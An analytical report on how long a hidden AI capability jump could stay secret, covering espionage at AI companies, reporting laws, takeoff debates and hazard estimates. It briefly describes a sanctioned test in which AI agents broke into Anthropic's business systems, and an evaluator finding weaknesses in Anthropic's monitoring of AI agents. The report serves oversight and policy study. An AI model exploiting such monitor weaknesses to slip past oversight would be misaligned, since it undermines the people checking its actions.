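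### The recorder at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder around September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined it had been there since about September 28. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with government, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend them.

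Security cameras had shown the arrested employee near the conference room half a dozen times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). After the device was found, OpenAI installed a camera inside the room, and the FBI alleges that it filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he had used an office tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, and that he left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere in the building.

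Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in October (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng.

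OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. The recorder's contents were encrypted. It was in place for about two days, so it could have captured only a few meetings. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

A recording of executives discussing an unreleased model could bring forward a rival's awareness date by months, but it would not help the rival much in building one. Stolen weights would be far worse, because a thief with enough computers could run the model at once, and the awareness date and the matching date would almost coincide. By contrast, Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb still left Soviet engineers with years of work.

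### The intrusion at Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software that Anthropic had bought from other companies (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral was testing under a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws in Anthropic's systems.

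According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents accessed salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

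Even if both accounts are right, the intrusion matters for secrecy, because an intruder can discover a hidden model without the weights. Staff discuss it in messages and meetings. Job offers might also show which teams are growing, months before outsiders could tell. Hostile groups have similar tools. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming tool to attack roughly 30 organisations.

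Both incidents became public because somebody caught the suspect or the intruder announced itself. Successful spies are missing from the record, as William Weisband was during his first years at Arlington Hall. Two known cases in one month are therefore a minimum for espionage against AI companies, and they are little help in estimating how often it succeeds.

### What companies must report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. Every quarter, developers must also send a confidential summary of their assessments of those internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. Both offices can share reports with other parts of government. A company has to publish a report on a particular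 model only when it makes the model available to outsiders.

AI developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. An unreleased model that works well and causes no accident triggers none of these deadlines.

Quarterly reports can also miss a model that is kept secret only briefly. If a report is due every 91 days and a new model is equally likely to enter internal use on any day, a report would come due during a 30-day period of secrecy only about a third of the time. Anthropic staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and the chance of a report coming due in a period that long is about 46 percent.

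Kwon and Casper find gaps in what these reports cover as well as when they arrive:

- Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.
- A company decides for itself which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. It could assess a model in January, retrain it a little every day through February, and consider each change too small to report.
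- Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check them.

New York requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to watch, while California has no register. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and the bill forbids only releasing a model that has not complied. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the bill's rules for years with an internal system before a whistleblower or a release exposed it.

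It is not settled whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the case that it does. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for their own use in the Union. The European Commission's guidelines also give a model used for internal processes as an example of one placed on the market.

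However, the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a system goes into service. Pistillo thinks the research exemption is narrow, and so do Kwon and Casper, who argue that it should not cover a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model. The phrase "in the Union" is also unclear. A company might argue that the Act does not apply if only its staff in California can use the model, although another clause covers systems whose output is used in Europe.

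The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, asks them to send the Commission's AI Office detailed reports on a model's abilities and on how they have used it to develop other models. The duty to write a report begins when the company places the model on the market. For a model that the company keeps internal, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to see mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of any serious incidents.

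Charnock and colleagues criticise both SB 53 and the code for not specifying what a company should disclose about internal models. They suggest reporting test scores at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also have companies report how long the models work without human direction and roughly how many employees can use them. The number of employees with access would be close to the number of insiders, which nobody has known for most historical secrets. To protect trade secrets, companies could give the details to regulators and auditors and publish only a summary.

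### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to outside audits under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). They must hire the auditors by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so auditors could start work a month before they have standards to check against. Auditors usually report to the company that hires them. None of the six companies is Chinese.

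Access of this kind can reveal problems that satellite images and quarterly summaries would not. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves (Axios, December 2026).

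Evaluators inside a company could learn of a capability jump when staff do, instead of up to three months later. If they reported to the government, it would know of the jump while rivals and the public did not. The waiting period would limit how far a company could extend its lead before anyone else found out, though it would not make a hidden model easier to see.

The table sets out how each kind of evidence could affect the three dates.

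| Evidence | Awareness date | Matching date | Disclosure date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, power and chip sales | Rivals can estimate capacity but not detect a jump | Helps to judge whether a rival has enough computers to catch up | Little effect |
| Resignations and press leaks | Can bring it forward by weeks or months | Little effect, since methods rarely leak | Often sets it |
| Hiring and silence in publications | Weak hints | Silence may delay it by keeping methods from rivals | Little effect |
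| Bugged rooms and stolen messages | Can bring it forward without the company knowing | Small effect | None unless somebody reveals the spying |
| Stolen model weights | Immediate for the thief | Almost immediate, given enough computers | None unless somebody reveals the theft |
| Confidential reports to regulators | None for rivals, unless the reports leak | None | None, though officials may learn within about three months |
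| Auditors and resident evaluators | None for rivals, unless one of them talks | None | Depends on whether they must publish |

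## Could an AI capability jump go unnoticed?

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they can't tell whether it has just used them to make a large advance. How much a hidden advance would matter depends on how far the project could get before anybody noticed. People have argued about this since 2008, mostly when discussing an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast.

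### Weeks or decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of such a change on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it again in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Hanson returned to it in 2014.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting one AI system to pull far ahead of everything else "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He reasoned that such an AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. Natural selection produced better animals without becoming much better at selecting, and scientists have advanced science with the same kind of brain that their ancestors had. An AI that redesigned itself would have no such fixed part.

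Hanson (2008), in *AI Go Foom*, summarised this argument, and Yudkowsky replied with an analogy. A labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed covers a distance that grows in a straight line. Suppose instead that his speed is proportional to the distance x he has already covered:

dx/dt = kx, so x = x₀ exp(kt).

If a man's speed is always k times his distance from the start, k is 0.1 per day, and he begins one metre along, he will be 22 kilometres along after 100 days. At his starting speed he would be 11 metres along. Yudkowsky thought an AI would either be too weak to improve itself or improve explosively, with little room between the two.

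Hanson replied that the largest accelerations in human history, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, were similar in size. He also said that writing and science did not cause the last two in the way Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require, and that an AI able to change itself might be unable to identify which changes would help. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's alternative as gradual, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades.

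If Yudkowsky was right, an intelligence explosion would be over before news of it could spread, so a project would hardly need to keep it secret. On Hanson's view, no single secret would give a project much of an advantage. The record so far supports Hanson's view that competitors stay close together. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's o3 overtook Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days in spring 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days that December. OpenAI's GPT-5 kept its lead over other companies for at most 103 days. But these dates cover only released products, and AI is advancing much faster in 2026 than a timescale of decades would imply.

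### Bostrom on lead times and project size

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compared the dates on which great powers acquired the same strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons and long-range missiles (summarised in *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace 2014). The second country was usually a few months to a few years behind the first. The gap was about one month for human spaceflight and 49 months for the atomic bomb.

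A lead of that length could be decisive if progress accelerated. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI project takes nine months to go from human-level ability to the point where the AI contributes most of its own improvement, and another three months to become far superior to humans. A rival starts six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival's AI doesn't contribute most of its own improvement until month 15, by which time the leader could have stopped the rival project.

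Bostrom also distinguished the people who work on a project from the people who control it. He thought a government could easily watch a few large projects but might miss a small one designed to be secret. Officials could also fail to take the danger seriously. KatjaGrace left open how well secrecy scales with the size of an innovative project, and suggested looking at cases such as Bletchley Park and the Manhattan Project. In the historical cases, the number of insiders mattered less than outside competition and the owner's reasons to talk.

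In a guest passage in the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that small groups with a new technology normally sell it, because it is worth more when more people use it. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive, which he considered unlikely. Leading AI companies now have much larger budgets, but even with $50 billion a year, a company would need a 200-fold gain to reach the same output, which is still enormous.

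### The case for concealment, and the answers to it

A 2025 online essay on secret intelligence explosions argued in detail that one could happen, although its author thought it somewhat unlikely. In the essay's scenario, a few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which cannot resign or meet journalists and whose memories the company can erase. The company could move its other researchers to ordinary projects to avoid mass layoffs that would attract attention.

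A company that restricts its best model to 100 people would remove most of the people who might talk, but it would lose the benefit of having many employees work with the model until AI workers can replace the others. Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview after a single day of checks because of that benefit. AI workers also leave written records of what they do, and an intruder who reached those records could learn more than any one employee knows. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours to reach Anthropic's internal messages.

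The second part of the argument is that a company could sell weaker models and spend the income on the hidden one. The essay gives a rough guess that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and notes that oil companies paid for a $54 billion gas project in Australia without government money. But investors in AI companies want to see growth, and customers will not stay with a product that falls behind. Rivals have overtaken the best public model within weeks, so the weaker product would have to be nearly as good as theirs. A company far enough ahead could sell a cut-down version that was still better than any rival's model, but rivals would then see the sudden improvement and look for its cause.

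Openness also helps companies recruit, since good researchers like to work on things that other people have heard of. This advantage shrinks as AI takes over research work, so it is one of the few objections to secrecy that a successful secret project would gradually remove by itself.

Companies may also hide an advance because they fear that a government might nationalise the project or shut it down, that a foreign state might steal the model and close the gap at once, or that rivals might race harder. But secrecy from the public gives little protection from foreign spies, who had sources inside the most secret Allied projects of the 1940s. Hiding a model from the company's own government is also legally risky, because California already requires summaries of the risks from internal models and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. One reader of the essay pointed out that if only one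 or two companies are capable of an intelligence explosion, governments need to watch only those.

The last argument for concealment is that nobody would believe a whistleblower. Companies and their critics have made so many dramatic claims about AI that an employee who announced an intelligence explosion might sound like one more enthusiast. A whistleblower would need evidence, such as internal logs or a result that outsiders could check. Such results now exist. A computer could check the Riemann proof, so an employee who leaked a proof of a famous open problem would not need to be trusted. Rival companies would also need less persuading than the public because they are better judges.

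None of these measures slows a rival's own research. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and neither would have been further ahead if it had silenced every employee.

### What researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

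The most common reason for expecting internal use, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. The shortage of computing power came up in ten interviews. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would be better off using its machines for research than renting them to customers for less than ten times their cost. Security or the risk that outsiders would copy the model came up in six interviews.

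On the other side, people in ten interviews cited the need for revenue and investment, and a startup founder said that people overrate the chance of secrecy because companies have to raise billions of dollars every year. People in seven interviews cited government intervention, and one researcher at a leading AI company said, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them." People in only three interviews argued that knowledge would spread whatever the company did, through job moves, spying or parallel discovery. The historical record suggests that this is the best argument about how soon rivals catch up.

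Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, ten out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 30 to 70 percent. An AI system, Claude, sorted the answers into the three groups. The paper's abstract also gives a higher figure for a broader expectation, with 17 of the 25 thinking companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

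A company can keep a model internal without keeping it secret. The participants generally meant that companies would withhold a model from customers, not that they would hide it from the government or deny it existed. Anthropic's Model 2 fits their forecast because the company did not plan to sell it but described it in a public report.

### Monthly hazards in three situations

The three estimates below start on the day insiders first use a model well above the previous trend. They treat each hazard h as constant, so the chance that the secret survives t months is exp(−ht). Rivals learn anything the public learns, so the hazard for rival awareness is the hazard for public disclosure plus the hazard from spies and private gossip. The ranges are wide because several inputs are judgements.

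**A large company with one model a step ahead.** The public learned of GPT-4 after about 7 months, Mythos Preview and Model 2 after about 1 month each, and the Claude variant behind the Riemann proof after about 1.4 months. Four disclosures in a total of 10.4 months give a hazard, or disclosure rate, of 0.38 a month. The true periods were probably longer, and the sample leaves out models that are still hidden, so 0.3 is a better guess.

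The recorder at OpenAI and the intrusion at Anthropic are two known breaches in 11 months. Across five leading companies, that is 2 / 55, or about 0.036 breaches per company per month. This count leaves out undetected breaches, so the estimate uses a rate of 0.1, which brings the awareness hazard to 0.4.

Rivals took about 18 months to match GPT-4, 14 to match OpenAI's first reasoning models and, on rough evidence, six to match Mythos's hacking ability. These three leads lasted 38 months in total, which implies that rivals match a lead at a rate of about 0.08 per month.

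**A company that keeps its best models internal, with under 100 insiders,** has a disclosure hazard of 0.06 a month, the sum of three rates. If one insider in 500 talks to a reporter each year, as the Axios story of November 2026 suggests, 100 insiders produce a hazard of 0.2 a year, or 0.017 a month. Accidental exposure adds 0.018 a month, based on one case, Mythos, in 55 company-months. The company might also decide to reveal the model, to raise money or because a regulator insists, and my guess for this is 0.025 a month.

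A small group gives spies and gossips fewer openings, so the estimate halves the hazard from them to 0.05, which brings the total awareness hazard to 0.11. The estimate also lowers the matching hazard, to 0.05, because rivals cannot study a product they have never seen. In the three leads just listed, no rival is known to have caught up during the 20 months before release, while all three leads ended in the 17 months after it.

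Nine secrets in the historical comparison belonged to states and carried legal penalties. They stayed hidden from the public for a combined 187 years, which gives a disclosure rate of 0.004 a month. Only two of them, the bomb and stealth aircraft, needed large plants, and the public learned of those much sooner, at a rate of 0.054 a month. A state AI project would have a large plant but no explosion to reveal it, so the estimate uses a rate between the two, 0.015 a month.

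Spies make awareness different. Of the eight state secrets with a usable awareness date, rivals knew of three (Venona, the bomb and stealth) before or about when they first worked. An AI project would resemble the last two, with many contractors, so the estimate assumes an even chance that a rival already has a source inside. If it does not, a hazard of 0.05 from later spying and 0.015 from disclosure applies:

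chance that no rival knows = 0.5 × exp(−0.065 t).

The estimated rate at which rivals match the lead is about 0.014 a month based on historical competitors and 0.08 based on the AI record. A rate of 0.03 assumes that the state has absorbed its leading companies, leaving only foreign rivals.

### How long each jump would stay hidden

For a company with under 100 insiders, the chance that the public hears nothing for six months is exp(−0.06 × 6) = exp(−0.36), or 70 percent. The other figures follow the same way. The range in the six-month column comes from the lowest and highest hazards that the evidence seems to allow.

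| Situation | What has not yet happened | Hazard per month | 1 month | 6 months (range) | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model a step ahead at a large company | Rival learns of it | 0.4 | 67% | 9% (under 1 to 34) | Under 1% |
| | Rival matches it | 0.08 | 92% | 62% (37 to 72) | 15% |
| | Public learns of it | 0.3 | 74% | 17% (under 1 to 42) | Under 1% |
| Internal models, under 100 insiders | Rival learns of it | 0.11 | 90% | 52% (22 to 79) | 7% |
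| | Rival matches it | 0.05 | 95% | 74% (41 to 84) | 30% |
| | Public learns of it | 0.06 | 94% | 70% (41 to 89) | 24% |
| State project | Rival learns of it | 0.065, after an even chance of a spy at the start | 47% | 34% (0 to 60) | 11% |
| | Rival matches it | 0.03 | 97% | 84% (62 to 92) | 49% |
| | Public learns of it | 0.015 | 99% | 91% (74 to 98) | 70% |

For the large company, the result depends mostly on how soon it chooses to announce. If every company waited as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4, there would be a 42 percent chance that the public would hear nothing for six months. If companies announced as quickly as in the three cases from 2026, the chance would be under 1 percent.

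For the small group, the company's willingness to keep the model secret also matters more than the number of insiders. If the number of insiders doubled, the chance that the public still doesn't know after six months would fall from 70 to 63 percent. If the company were four times as likely to reveal the model, that chance would fall to 44 percent. This comparison depends on the insider leak rate, which is a rough guess based on a single news story.

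The state project's result depends on whether a foreign service has a spy inside at the start. Without one, the chance that no rival knows after six months rises from 34 to 68 percent, and with one it is zero. The estimate for rivals matching the project depends on whether private companies keep working outside it. If they do, the hazard is closer to 0.08 a month, and the chance that no rival has matched the project after six months falls from 84 to 62 percent.

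These hazards also give a rough test of the older arguments. In a 12-month takeoff, like Bostrom's example, a company with under 100 insiders would have about an even chance of keeping the public unaware until the end, and a 27 percent chance of keeping rivals unaware that long. In a one-week takeoff, even the large company would have a 91 percent chance of keeping rivals unaware. So the danger of a secret intelligence explosion depends far more on its speed than on how well anyone keeps the secret.

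The 24-month figures are the least reliable, because most of the secrets that last two years could come from a few unusually well-guarded projects.

### Knowing of a jump without knowing its size

The table covers only whether outsiders know that a jump has happened. They may know this and still badly misjudge its size. Readers of the November 2026 Axios story, for instance, learned that stronger models existed but not how much stronger they were.

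A better-documented example comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress by log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average of

−ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right continuation rose from about 40 to 47 percent.

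OpenAI published these figures on November 22, 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), called the release rare transparency and welcomed evidence from a closed company that pretraining was still improving. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thanked OpenAI for sharing the data even though this put it at a real disadvantage.

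Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Outsiders had been using many of the models involved, but they could not measure the acceleration for about nine months.

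OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that from 0.76 would take 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old rate, but about five to six months at the new one. An outsider who knew that OpenAI had better models, but not how much faster they were improving, could have been wrong by years about when those capabilities would arrive.

Outsiders had some public clues to the size of the jump. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains it. Outsiders widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in about March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, so the steep line need not mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development. gw treats this as the default explanation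 rather than an established fact. It implies that a careful outsider could have guessed a jump was coming, though not that the slope would be seven times as steep.

The size of this jump stayed secret for nine months, until the company chose to reveal it. That implies a hazard of 0.11 a month, which gives such a secret an 89 percent chance of lasting one month, 51 percent of lasting six and 7 percent of lasting 24. With a single case, the 95 percent confidence interval for the hazard runs from 0.003 to 0.41, so these figures are only a starting point. They suggest that the size of a jump at a large company stays hidden longer than the jump itself.

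Companies can also reveal how capable a model is without revealing how they made it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* lists openness about capabilities separately from openness about source code, science and data. Rivals could learn from OpenAI's figures how good its base models were, but not how to train one.

Anthropic followed on December 4, when its co-founder Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that AI companies rarely share such data. Kaplan also pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Much of the advance in OpenAI's first reasoning models came from that stage, so a published loss curve would have given rivals little warning.
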